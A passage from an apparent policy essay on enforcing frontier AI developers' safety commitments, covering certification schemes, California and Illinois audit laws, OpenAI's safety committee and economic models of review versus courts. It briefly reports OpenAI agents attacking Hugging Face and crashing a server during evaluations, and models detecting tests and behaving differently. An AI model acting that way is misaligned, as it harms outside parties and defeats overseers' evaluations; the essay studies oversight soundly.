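The government could authorise several bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Developers might all choose the most lenient one, so Ball's design includes safeguards. The government can withdraw a body's licence if it ignores breaches, and the body can withdraw a developer's certification. The legal protection also does not cover reckless or deceitful conduct. These safeguards let officials judge the reviewer instead of the model, which is easier, but officials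 would still need enough expertise to recognise a lenient reviewer before an accident exposed it.

A more serious objection is that immunity removes the court's check on the reviewer. When a victim sues, discovery can show what the developer knew and whether the reviewer missed it. Under Ball's scheme, many of those suits would end before discovery, even when a careful reviewer would have prevented the harm. The exception for recklessness would help only victims who already have some evidence of it.

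The objection has limits because the protection covers only tort claims over misuse by customers. California could still have brought its consumer protection claim that OpenAI misdescribed its precautions. Hugging Face would also have kept any claim it had, because the attack on it came from OpenAI's own tests rather than a customer's misuse.

Narrower protection, however, gives developers less reason to accept supervision. Courts are often reluctant to hold a manufacturer responsible for a customer's crime, so developers may not much fear suits over such crimes. If they do, it is because victims might win, and the scheme would take that chance away from victims. Ball's exchange can be justified if the reviewers prevent more harm than the threat of those lawsuits would have. Nobody has tried it with AI developers, so there is little evidence either way.

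Suppose OpenAI had joined such a scheme before February 2026. A reviewer reads the Preparedness Framework and asks whether a High cyber rating alone is enough to require misalignment safeguards. OpenAI answers that the model must also be capable of long-range autonomy. The private body has its own standard of care, so the reviewer does not have to work out what OpenAI meant by the framework's wording. The reviewer asks for the autonomy tests and the number of staff who will use the model, and concludes that OpenAI needs the safeguards.

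OpenAI still makes the final decision. It can then add the missing safeguards, or it can release the model without them and lose its certification. That penalty is an odd match for this dispute, because the safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions, while OpenAI would lose its protection from lawsuits over what customers do.

### What California kept of the idea

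The California Senate considered a similar exchange in the spring of 2025. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March version of SB 813 gave civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model or application if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified it. This was broader than Ball's offer, which covered only misuse by customers.

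By May, SB 813 no longer offered immunity. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) instead describes a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified AI had taken reasonable care. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the organisation behind the bill. Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal.

The version of SB 813 that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 does not include the presumption. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, in which the only legal protection left is a rule of evidence. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

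Under the March 2025 version, the hospital in the earlier example could not have recovered damages from the developer of a certified model. Under the May version, it could have sued, but the court would have assumed that the developer took reasonable care until the hospital produced evidence to the contrary. Under the law as enacted, a jury may hear about the audit and decide how much weight to give it.

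The enacted rule can also help the victim, because it makes the audit relevant whether or not the developer passed. If an auditor had warned the developer about the weakness that the criminal later used, the hospital's lawyers would want the jury to know. California has therefore largely avoided the objection to Ball's immunity, but it has also removed most of developers' incentive to join the scheme.

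#### Designated reviewers and registered auditors

SB 813 creates a voluntary credential. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must work out how to designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. In setting the criteria, the agency must consider whether an applicant has technically competent staff, manages conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. A designated organisation may charge those companies market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

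The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example over a conflict of interest, a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity. Each organisation will send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on its methods and relevant changes in its funding. The law does not require the report to include the results of individual assessments.

No developer has to hire one of these organisations. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". The state has also avoided writing its own safety standard. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version would have created a commission to publish minimum standards for legal compliance and more advanced ones for safety. The final law has no commission, so applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the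 agency considers existing standards when it decides whom to designate.

AB 1405, a second law that Newsom signed the same day, regulates auditors more generally. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must first register with the same agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the controls or processes a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows its framework under SB 53 seems to qualify.

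Registration is much easier to obtain than designation. An auditor submits its contact details, any accreditations, and short descriptions of its services and methods. The agency publishes this information with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. AB 1405 relies more on rules of conduct. An auditor may not assess its own work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also may not assign an audit to anyone who, as an employee of the company, had a material role in the audited work during the previous 12 months.

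The rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit is weaker. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join OpenAI could therefore give it a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants follow the rules of their own profession instead, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

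The auditor must report what it examined, what deficiencies it found and whether the company followed any internal safety standards within the audit's scope. It must also describe material gaps in the information it received, so a company cannot withhold evidence and then present the report as complete. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after notice and a chance to correct the problem. The agency can also refer it to the attorney general.

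If a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex arose in 2029, an auditor would compare the release with the framework only if OpenAI had hired one. The auditor might report that the misalignment safeguards were missing, or that OpenAI had refused to say how many staff were using the model. Even then, OpenAI could release the model immediately, and the public might never learn of the report.

The audit would become more useful if the attorney general later investigated a breach of SB 53. The auditor must keep its report and supporting documents for at least ten years, so investigators could request a record made before anyone was preparing for a lawsuit. A court would then decide whether OpenAI had violated its framework. California's two laws give the court better evidence, but the developer alone still decides whether to release the model.

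### A compulsory audit in Illinois

Illinois became the third state with a safety law for the largest AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. It was the first to require independent audits of them, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) also finds no similar duty in California's law or New York's.

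Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places its main duties on the same large developers as SB 53. From 1 January 2028, they must follow a published framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main section, which includes the developer's duty to follow its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, apart from the auditor's fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

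The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may protect its secrets by making the auditor read documents on its premises or by restricting note-taking. The auditor's report must explain any material departure from the law's requirements, recommend improvements and assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

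Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may keep its permitted redactions even if those officials ask for access, so they could have trouble judging whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a breach.

#### How a compliance review could work

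The statute leaves much of the method to the auditor. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) set out the choices in detail in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. The paper covers voluntary reviews, but Illinois auditors will face most of the same questions. It distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company followed its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks.

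The proposed reviewers include the four largest accounting firms, organisations such as METR that test models, security auditors, consultants and law firms. Accounting firms know how to examine a company but have little experience of dangerous AI capabilities, while METR has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The more demanding versions of the proposal therefore combine an accounting firm with technical specialists.

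Homewood and colleagues sort the information a reviewer might see into four kinds. Structural information, such as published policies and organisation charts, describes how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural information, such as internal reports, describes how it puts those intentions into practice. Operational information, which can come from staff interviews, shows whether people follow the procedures. Technical information concerns the models and computer systems. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the public had mostly structural information. Finding out how many staff used the model and what state its safeguards were in would have required operational and technical information.

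A reviewer could judge compliance by reading the framework and comparing it with what happened. The reviewer could also translate the framework into a list of controls, each specific enough to check. For example, "Safeguards for large-scale internal deployment" might become "before 500 employees can use a High model, an engineer confirms that monitoring is running". A third method is to score how mature each of the company's processes is, from improvised to routine and well measured.

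A list of controls would probably have prevented much of the February dispute. Whoever wrote the control for misalignment safeguards would have had to state when it applied, and would soon have noticed that long-range autonomy appeared in one column of OpenAI's table but not the other. OpenAI could then have publicly corrected its framework before it had a model waiting for release.

| | Minimal review | More ambitious | Comprehensive | What Illinois requires |
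|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer** | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and a testing organisation | An accounting firm and experts in each risk | A competent firm with access to experts on frontier safety |
| **Information** | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four kinds | Everything reasonably necessary |
| **Method** | Read the framework as written | A short list of controls | A full list of controls | Generally accepted auditing standards |
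| **Publication** | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report | A summary and a redacted report |
| **Effect on releases** | None | Some wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some wait until it complies in key areas | None |
| **Timing** | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months | Every year |

Illinois requires more to be published than even the comprehensive review suggested by Homewood and colleagues, but its audit has no more effect on a release than their minimal review, so a developer may keep selling a model that the auditor has criticised.

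Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because employees tend to work more carefully when they know an audit is coming. Staff also sometimes tell an outsider about problems they have kept from their managers. Reviews could also reassure competitors. If OpenAI had reliable evidence that its rivals were keeping their promises, it would find it harder to justify lowering its safeguards to match theirs.

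The paper acknowledges that review has several drawbacks. A reviewer with access to security systems can leak what it learns or become a target for thieves. One study cited in the paper found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviews also take up the time of managers, engineers and lawyers, and they cost money, perhaps too much for small developers. Staff may censor themselves if they know an outsider will read their messages. A reviewer can also reach the wrong conclusion, which may damage a careful company's reputation or create false confidence in a careless one.

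Companies can reduce the security risk by logging which files a reviewer opens, dividing access among several people and keeping sensitive documents in a supervised room. The Illinois law expressly permits several such precautions. Illinois has also mostly dealt with the objection about small companies by requiring the audit only of developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The danger of false confidence is harder to remove. A favourable audit would show that OpenAI had followed its framework, but many readers would conclude that its models were safe.

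Timing is also a problem in Illinois. If OpenAI released a model like GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2028, an annual auditor might not report on it until December. The auditor could look at the autonomy tests and the number of internal users, and would have to choose between OpenAI's reading of the framework and the Midas Project's. If the auditor found a material deviation, the report would have to explain it and OpenAI's reasons for it. OpenAI would publish a redacted version by January 2029, and by then it might well have replaced the model.

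The Illinois attorney general could then sue. A developer that fails to comply with its framework or to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Nobody else can sue under the act, though victims keep their rights under other laws. The auditor's finding would not bind the court, but it would give the attorney general a detailed expert account of the breach from the start. California's attorney general had no right to receive such an account in February 2026. The audit would come too late to stop that release, but it could affect the next one if OpenAI's managers expected the same auditor to return.

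### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can act before a model is released. It is a committee of the OpenAI nonprofit, whose board appoints and can remove the directors of the company that builds the models. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that October to get its restructuring approved. The memorandum requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

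The committee can demand extra precautions, and can halt a release even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is not a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly receive. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

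Doubt about GPT-5.3-Codex first arose inside OpenAI, when the model crossed the company's cyber thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group found no long-range autonomy in the model, and OpenAI released it. According to Fortune, the Midas Project later argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

The committee could have insisted on that without deciding which reading of the framework was correct, because its power does not depend on a breach. It could have asked for misalignment safeguards solely because OpenAI's evidence about autonomy was thin. Neither a court enforcing the framework nor an auditor who only checks compliance could have done this.

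Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee questioned the release. Kolter has testified that the committee met no resistance the two times it formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data delayed models on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but could learn little about when or why the committee had acted. OpenAI has also not published how it interprets "safety and security", the phrase that defines what the committee can approve or refuse.

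The committee also depends on what the company tells it. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI staff linked agents' suspicious activity to the evaluation that later led to the Hugging Face attack, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July, two days before the agents' recorded activity against Hugging Face began.

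The committee's authority extends to how OpenAI develops models, so it could arguably have intervened at either point. Not For Private Gain does not know whether anyone told the committee. The group also found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. A few part-time directors can refuse to approve a release when management brings them a report, but they are much less likely to notice a problem in a test over a holiday weekend.

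#### If the committee does not act

If the committee lets a dangerous release go ahead, the nonprofit's full board could step in, since it can remove the company's directors. But the two boards have nearly the same members. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that within a year the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who are not on the company's board. Ten months after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not yet named the second. OpenAI had appointed two new directors to both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

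The attorneys general are the other check. California's attorney general can question OpenAI's senior managers every quarter, and disputes under the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court. This court oversight gives OpenAI's undertakings a legal force that Anthropic's arrangements for external review lack. OpenAI also cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent.

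The court could easily enforce the parts of the memorandum that concern structure. If OpenAI weakened the committee without notice or put its chair on the company's board, the attorney general could prove the breach from documents. A decision not to halt a release would be much harder to challenge, because the memorandum gives the committee the power to halt releases but no duty to use it in any particular case.

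The strongest argument would be that the company's directors had broken their duty to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety decisions. An email in which a director supported a release because it would raise the share price would be powerful evidence. Without such evidence, a director could say, perhaps sincerely, that releasing a useful model quickly served the mission.

Bonta did not list the memorandum among the legal grounds on the first page of his complaint over the Hugging Face attack. The laws he chose let him challenge OpenAI's actions and statements without proving why its directors allowed them. Hugging Face and the Midas Project are not parties to the memorandum, so if they thought the committee had failed, they would probably have to persuade an attorney general to act.

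## When leaving a commitment unenforced is defensible

A court may be unable to establish that OpenAI's safety committee should have stopped a release, even if everyone at the committee's meeting knew it. Economists who study contracts call a fact observable if the people involved can see it for themselves, and verifiable if they could also prove it to a court.

Much of business depends on promises about things that nobody could prove. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) studies relational contracts, informal agreements that the parties keep because they value their future dealings. A formal contract must specify in advance what each party has to do, in terms that a judge can check afterwards, whereas a relational contract can depend on anything both parties notice, including things that would have cost too much to describe beforehand. Even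 a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers had important gaps, which informal agreements covered.

It is reasonable to keep some safety commitments out of court because a developer's staff may know that a test was careless without being able to define "careless" in a policy. But Baker and colleagues assume that both sides see the outcome, and when a developer makes a promise to the public, the public mostly does not know how the developer tested the model. The economists' argument for informal enforcement therefore applies only if someone monitors the developer on the public's behalf and can impose consequences for a breach.

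Economists also disagree about how firm the line is between observable and verifiable. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, criticised theories that take gaps in contracts for granted, arguing that the parties can often write in a procedure that makes them reveal what they both know. Suppose a developer and its reviewer both saw a safeguard fail. Their contract could require each to report separately to a court, and make both pay if the reports differ. The judge would not have to understand the safeguard. The two could agree to lie in this crude version, so economists have designed longer procedures in which one side can challenge the other's report and each does best by telling the truth.

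*Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (Hart and Moore, 1999) presents a model in which parties have good reason to leave gaps in their contracts. The parties cannot rule out renegotiating later, and as their situation becomes more complex, even the best contract becomes little better than no contract. A developer and a reviewer it pays could likewise agree afterwards to drop an awkward question.

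Still, how much a court can verify depends partly on what records people keep and who may speak. California protects whistleblowers and requires auditors to keep their records for ten years, and both measures help judges check what insiders noticed. A developer that resists such measures has a weak claim that courts know too little to judge it.

### Precise rules and open standards

A promise can also be hard to enforce because nobody has yet decided exactly what it requires. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished laws by whether their content is set before or after people act. A speed limit is a rule because lawmakers choose the number before anyone drives, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard because a judge decides afterward what was reasonable.

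Rules usually cost more to write, since somebody has to study the problem first. Standards cost more to apply, and people find it harder to tell in advance what they require. The choice therefore depends on how often the same situation arises. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply to each case, while a standard costs 10 to write and 4 to apply. The rule costs less in total if it covers more than 30 cases.

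Few companies build frontier models, and each major release raises somewhat different questions. A rule about a dangerous capability may be out of date long before it has covered 30 releases, as Anthropic found with its early tests of biological knowledge. A rule that sets a deadline for publishing a report is less likely to go out of date, because nearly the same situation recurs every few months.

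Kaplow also separated the choice between a rule and a standard from how detailed a law is. A developer can publish forty pages on how it weighs risks and still have only a standard, if it decides the weights case by case. A one-sentence commitment such as "Never connect this machine to the internet" is a rule. The length of a safety framework is therefore a poor guide to how much of it a court could enforce.

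OpenAI's promise that its safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm is a standard, which is reasonable to write when nobody knows enough to write a rule. Courts apply open standards all the time, as when juries in negligence cases hear experts and decide what care was reasonable. But judges have worked out what a careful driver or surgeon does from many past accidents, and they've had hardly any cases about frontier AI. A developer also knows better than anyone what a precaution would have cost it, so it can exploit an open standard by exaggerating that cost afterwards.

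### Acting before the harm or after it

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared making companies pay for accidents with telling them beforehand what precautions to take. He thought the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm, whether it would be sued at all, and how much each system costs to run.

Developers of frontier AI know the most about their own models, which is a reason to let them choose their precautions and make them pay for any damage. But the worst accidents would cause more damage than a developer could pay for, and victims may not be able to trace an attack to a particular model.

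Shavell analysed part of this problem mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Suppose, using invented figures, that a company could pay at most $10 billion and has a 50% chance of escaping a suit. It expects to pay $5 billion for an accident that does $100 billion of damage, so it takes too little care. A regulator can require more care, but it knows too little about each company's risks to require the right amount. In the model, neither liability nor regulation is always better, and using both generally works best.

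An enforceable safety commitment applies before any harm occurs, as regulation does, but the developer writes it using its own knowledge, so a court does not have to work out the right precaution. The weakness is that the developer also chooses how much to promise.

### Comparing the expected losses

A simple formula can compare the forums that might judge a commitment, such as a court or a review body. The expected loss from using a forum is

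**L = b·m·H + (1 − b)·f·C + K**

Here b is the chance that the developer seriously breaches the commitment, m is the chance that the forum misses such a breach, and H is the harm that follows from a missed breach. If there was no breach, f is the chance that the forum finds one anyway, and C is the loss that mistake causes. K is the cost of running the forum. A finding that comes too late, or that the developer ignores, should count as a miss, because the harm still happens.

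b differs between forums because a developer that fears a penalty is less likely to break its promise. C can also be much larger than the loss from delaying one safe model. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that when courts make errors, companies cannot predict their liability and cut back on useful activity. They suggest that officials should sometimes assess risks in advance and set safety standards, and that meeting those standards should remove liability in some situations and only reduce the penalties in others. California considered giving certified AI developers immunity but settled for letting a jury decide how much weight to give an audit.

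Suppose that H is 1,000 and C is 100. All the numbers in this illustration are invented.

| | b | m | f | K | Loss from missed breaches | Loss from false findings | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Review body** | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 30 | 9 | 40 |
| **Court** | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3 | 35 | 27.9 | 65.9 |
| **Review body that misses more** | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 60 | 9 | 70 |
| **Court with clearer standards** | 0.07 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 21 | 9.3 | 33.3 |

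The threat of a penalty in court makes a serious breach less likely, but a court understands the technology less well than an oversight body does, so it misses more breaches and makes more false findings. Overall, review is better by 25.9. Of that, 18.9 comes from avoiding false findings, so someone who thinks that mistakenly holding back a safe model does little harm has much less reason to prefer review.

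The ranking is easy to reverse. If the reviewer misses 60% of breaches instead of 30%, its loss rises to 70, which is more than the court's. If clearer standards let the court make fewer mistakes, the court's loss falls to 33.3, which is less than the reviewer's even when the reviewer misses only 30% of breaches.

When H is very large, only b·m makes a noticeable difference to the total. If H were a million, missed breaches would add 30,000 under review and 35,000 under the court. When H is 1,000, the reviewer can miss up to about 56% of breaches before the court does better, but that limit falls to 35% when H is very large.

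Using both forums can be worse than using review alone. If they make mistakes independently and a finding by either is enough to stop the developer, together they would miss only 15% of breaches but would wrongly find a breach 37% of the time. With b at 0.07 and K at 4, the loss would be 48.9, higher than with review alone. Using both would do better only if H were above about 1,460. In practice, a court would rely partly on the reviewer's evidence, so the two would share some mistakes.

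There are no good estimates of these quantities for AI developers, so the formula can't be used to choose a forum, but it can show what two people disagree about. For example, one may think courts would miss too much, while the other thinks reviewers would.

### When reputation is enough

A review body without legal power depends on the developer's concern for its reputation. Baker and colleagues work out when such a concern is strong enough to make someone keep a promise. In a simplified version of their model, a buyer promises a supplier a bonus for good work. After the supplier delivers, the buyer could save money by refusing to pay the bonus. But the supplier would never trust the buyer's informal promises again, and both would fall back on ordinary dealings that are worth less to them.

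The buyer will pay the promised bonus if it is no larger than the present value of what the buyer would lose by cheating, which is the yearly loss divided by the interest rate. If trust is worth an extra 2 a year and the interest rate is 10%, the buyer would lose 20 by cheating, so it will pay a bonus of 10. At an interest rate of 25% it would lose only 8, so it would do better to cheat. The supplier may also be tempted to cheat, so the full condition is that both sides' temptations add up to no more than the value of the relationship over the best alternative.

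In this model the other side always notices a breach. A developer might hide one, so the condition for a safety commitment needs another term:

**p·V > G**

Here p is the chance that someone who matters detects the breach, V is the future value the developer would then lose, and G is what it gains by breaking the promise. The developer in the earlier example would gain $50 million by releasing a model a month early. If people's trust is worth $20 million a year to the company and it discounts the future at 10% a year, V is $200 million, and a 25% chance of detection is just enough to cancel the gain. If its managers think the next few years will decide the race, they may discount the future at 40% a year. V is then only $50 million, and even certain detection would only cancel the gain.

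The public also has less power over a developer than the supplier has over the buyer. People who might be harmed by a cyberattack often aren't the developer's customers, so they can't withdraw their business. V depends mainly on others, such as researchers who might resign, companies that might buy from a rival, and officials who might respond with stricter laws. A good reviewer can raise p, but if none of these people care about the commitment, the reviewer's report will do the developer little harm.

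Watson observes in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* that "at some level all enforcement is self-enforcement". Court enforcement also depends on people having reasons to act. An attorney general has to think a case is worth bringing, and a company has to expect to be worse off defying an order than obeying it. If the law adds a penalty F, the condition becomes p·(V + F) > G. SB 53's penalties are too small to change the result much, but its reporting duties may do more by raising p.

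#### How enforcing one promise affects the others

A company that is legally required to keep some of its promises may treat the rest differently. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) studies firms that pay workers partly by a measure a court can verify and partly by the firm's own judgement. One example is Sears, which paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into unnecessary repairs, and California officials prepared to close the car repair business throughout the state.

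In their model, a worker's effort affects both the worker's real contribution and the measured result, but the ratio between the two effects changes from day to day. If the ratio averages 1 and has variance v, the best bonus on the measured result is 1/(1 + v) of what it would be for a perfect measure, or a quarter when v is 3.

Likewise, a large penalty for skipping promised safety tests makes sense if the tests measure the danger well. If they don't, the penalty pushes the developer to run the tests and neglect the dangers they miss. Karnofsky worried that Anthropic's old security standard had a similar effect.

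The firm can correct for a bad measure by promising an extra bonus based on its own judgement, but no court can enforce that promise. A better measure can weaken the promise, because a firm with an almost perfect measure can manage well without the worker's trust and has too little to lose by cheating. In other circumstances, a better measure makes the relationship more valuable, so the firm is more careful to keep its word. In their published 1994 version, Baker and colleagues describe circumstances in which neither a contract based on the measure nor one based on the firm's judgement is profitable alone, but a combination is.

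Enforcing SB 53 could weaken or strengthen voluntary commitments. If customers and staff treat bare compliance with the law as good enough, a developer loses little by dropping its stricter promises. But a good reputation becomes more valuable if the reports required by law help outsiders see which developers keep such promises.

### Five conditions

The formula and the reputation condition suggest when leaving a commitment unenforced in court is defensible. The standard must be one that outsiders cannot yet apply. The reviewer must see more than a court would, see it sooner, and have reason to report against the company. Other people must be able to discover the reviewer's mistakes before they lead to irreversible harm.

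#### Outsiders cannot yet apply the standard

If outsiders can apply a standard, a court can hear from them and make fewer mistakes, so review by an oversight body loses much of its advantage. Outsiders can't yet apply standards for some of the worst risks. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined each clause of a federal law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. She points out that no agreed method exists for measuring loss of control, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. OpenAI would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, develop the methods later. The proposal also uses "severe risk" in several duties without defining it.

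Lawmakers may not be able to fix this quickly. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later, according to Khan, it still wasn't settled which incidents companies must report. Congress could much more easily require companies to publish safety frameworks and reports, because it could start from existing company documents, SB 53 and the European code.

One way to test whether this condition still holds is to give several independent teams the same file on a past release and ask each whether the developer kept its promise. If they usually agreed, outsiders could apply the standard and a court could rely on them. If they disagreed, whether the promise should stay unenforced would depend on the reason. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose largely from unclear drafting, which is a poor reason to keep a promise out of court because OpenAI could have fixed it without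 any advance in science.

#### The reviewer sees more, and sooner

A reviewer inside a company can see evidence sooner than a court can, but will see more of it only with enough access. A reviewer who reads only the company's own report may know less than an attorney general with a subpoena, as California's figure of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI suggests.

Access may also become less useful as models improve. Rost contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS is hard to assess because its maker keeps the method secret, so disclosure would let any reviewer with statistical training examine it. Some recent AI models detect when they are being tested and behave differently, and Rost argues that even full access to their weights and training logs does not solve this problem.

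This weakens the case for trusting a reviewer but doesn't make the case for a court much stronger, since a judge would probably rely on the same tests. It also favours promises that don't depend on how a model behaves when tested, such as a promise to keep dangerous experiments on isolated machines.

To check whether a reviewer still has an advantage, someone could compare when it and outsiders learned of each serious incident. This condition would no longer hold if victims or journalists repeatedly found out first, or if the developer began withholding raw test results or supplying them only after a release.

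#### The reviewer has reason to report against the company

A reviewer who finds a breach but doesn't report it is no more useful than one who missed it, so the reputation condition applies to reviewers too. Suppose an auditor would lose a $2 million contract by criticising a developer, and there is a 10% chance that anyone would discover its silence. Criticising the developer would be in the auditor's financial interest only if the auditor stood to lose more than $20 million in other business if its silence were discovered.

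Reviewers are more likely to speak up if the developer cannot easily dismiss them, if they have many other clients, or if the law punishes them for hiding what they found. They also need permission to publish, or at least to inform an official who can act. Anthropic bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, which removes one temptation, but a reviewer may still hope to be hired again.

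It would be a bad sign if a developer replaced its reviewer soon after a critical report, or if reviewers kept leaving for jobs at the companies they had assessed. A long run of favourable reports is harder to interpret, because the developer may have behaved well. An official could find out more by including a known breach in the files for a practice review and seeing whether the reviewer reported it.

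#### Others can discover the reviewer's mistakes

If a reviewer that once missed 30% of breaches started missing 60%, nobody would move the commitment to another forum unless they noticed the change. Rost gives the Food and Drug Administration's system for approving AI medical devices a strong rating for accountability. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a database of adverse events and can order recalls. If it wrongly approves a program that misreads scans, reports from hospitals may reveal the mistake. Rost made these ratings alone and accepts that another analyst might disagree in borderline cases, but it is fairly clear how the database helps outsiders check the agency.

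AI catastrophes are too rare to show whether a reviewer is reliable. Suppose a reviewer wrongly clears one release in 20, and one in 100 of those mistakes leads to a catastrophe. That averages one catastrophe per 2,000 releases, so 50 releases without one would be almost no evidence that the reviewer is reliable. To assess the reviewer, other people would have to recheck its evidence and study near misses.

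Leaving a commitment unenforced is defensible only while someone outside the reviewing organisation can repeat its main checks, which requires access to the relevant information. As Khan reads OpenAI's proposal, an annual auditor would test whether a developer followed its own framework, but nobody would check whether the developer's public report was complete or its redactions justified. She suggests filing a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator and having someone settle disputes over redactions. A second reviewer adds little if it relies on the same tests and data as the first.

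#### Mistakes surface before irreversible harm

Reputation works through future dealings. A buyer can stop trusting a supplier that cheats, but a catastrophe may leave no later chance to correct a bad reviewer. This matters less when the developer runs a model only on its own servers, because it can patch a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model. It can't get the copies back once it has published the model's weights or a thief has taken them.

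A warning is also useless unless someone acts on it. OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity by the company's agents before the attack on Hugging Face, but they let the tests continue. Under OpenAI's proposal for federal law, the government could evaluate a model before release but could not block the release, and the developer could proceed if the evaluator missed a deadline. Anthropic's proposal, made eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. That power would make an early warning much more useful.

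This condition is no longer met when harm reaches outsiders before any reviewer has warned of it, or when a developer takes an irreversible step before the review is finished. A lawsuit for damages would also come too late. For irreversible steps, a binding promise to wait for the review is safer, because a court could enforce it by ordering the developer not to proceed.

### Promises to follow a procedure

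None of these conditions is a strong reason to leave simple procedural promises unenforced. Outsiders can already check whether most of these promises were kept, and a judge would seldom get such facts wrong, so the harm from false findings would be small. In most such cases, the reviewer doesn't need to understand AI better than the judge does, because the question isn't about AI.

Some of the conditions are reasons to enforce procedural promises. A reviewer sees more if the developer must provide its test results. Other people can discover the reviewer's mistakes only if the records survive. A warning is more likely to arrive in time if the developer must finish the review before it releases the model. When a developer asks people to trust a review body instead of a court, they can reasonably ask for enforceable promises about how that body will work.

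A court could enforce a procedure that turns out to be useless or punish a trivial delay, but the developer can openly revise the procedure and the judge can keep the penalty small. Some promises that look procedural also depend on judgement. If a developer promises to report "significant" incidents by a deadline, a court could enforce the deadline more confidently than the choice of what to report, because "significant" is open to interpretation.

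Developers could often separate the technical judgement from its enforcement. OpenAI could promise to stop training within 24 hours if a named outside reviewer declared that a model had reached Critical. The reviewer would make the technical judgement, and a court would only have to establish that the reviewer had made the declaration and that training had continued past the deadline. Building contracts often work this way, making a payment due when an architect certifies the work. But a declaration would cost OpenAI much more under this arrangement, so the company would have a stronger reason to choose a reviewer who was unlikely to make one.

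## Whether unenforced commitments are kept, and whether legal risk thins them

Court enforcement would add little if developers already keep their safety promises, and it could do harm if the threat of a penalty makes them promise less. Both claims can be checked, though mostly against documents that the developers published themselves.

### Grading the White House commitments

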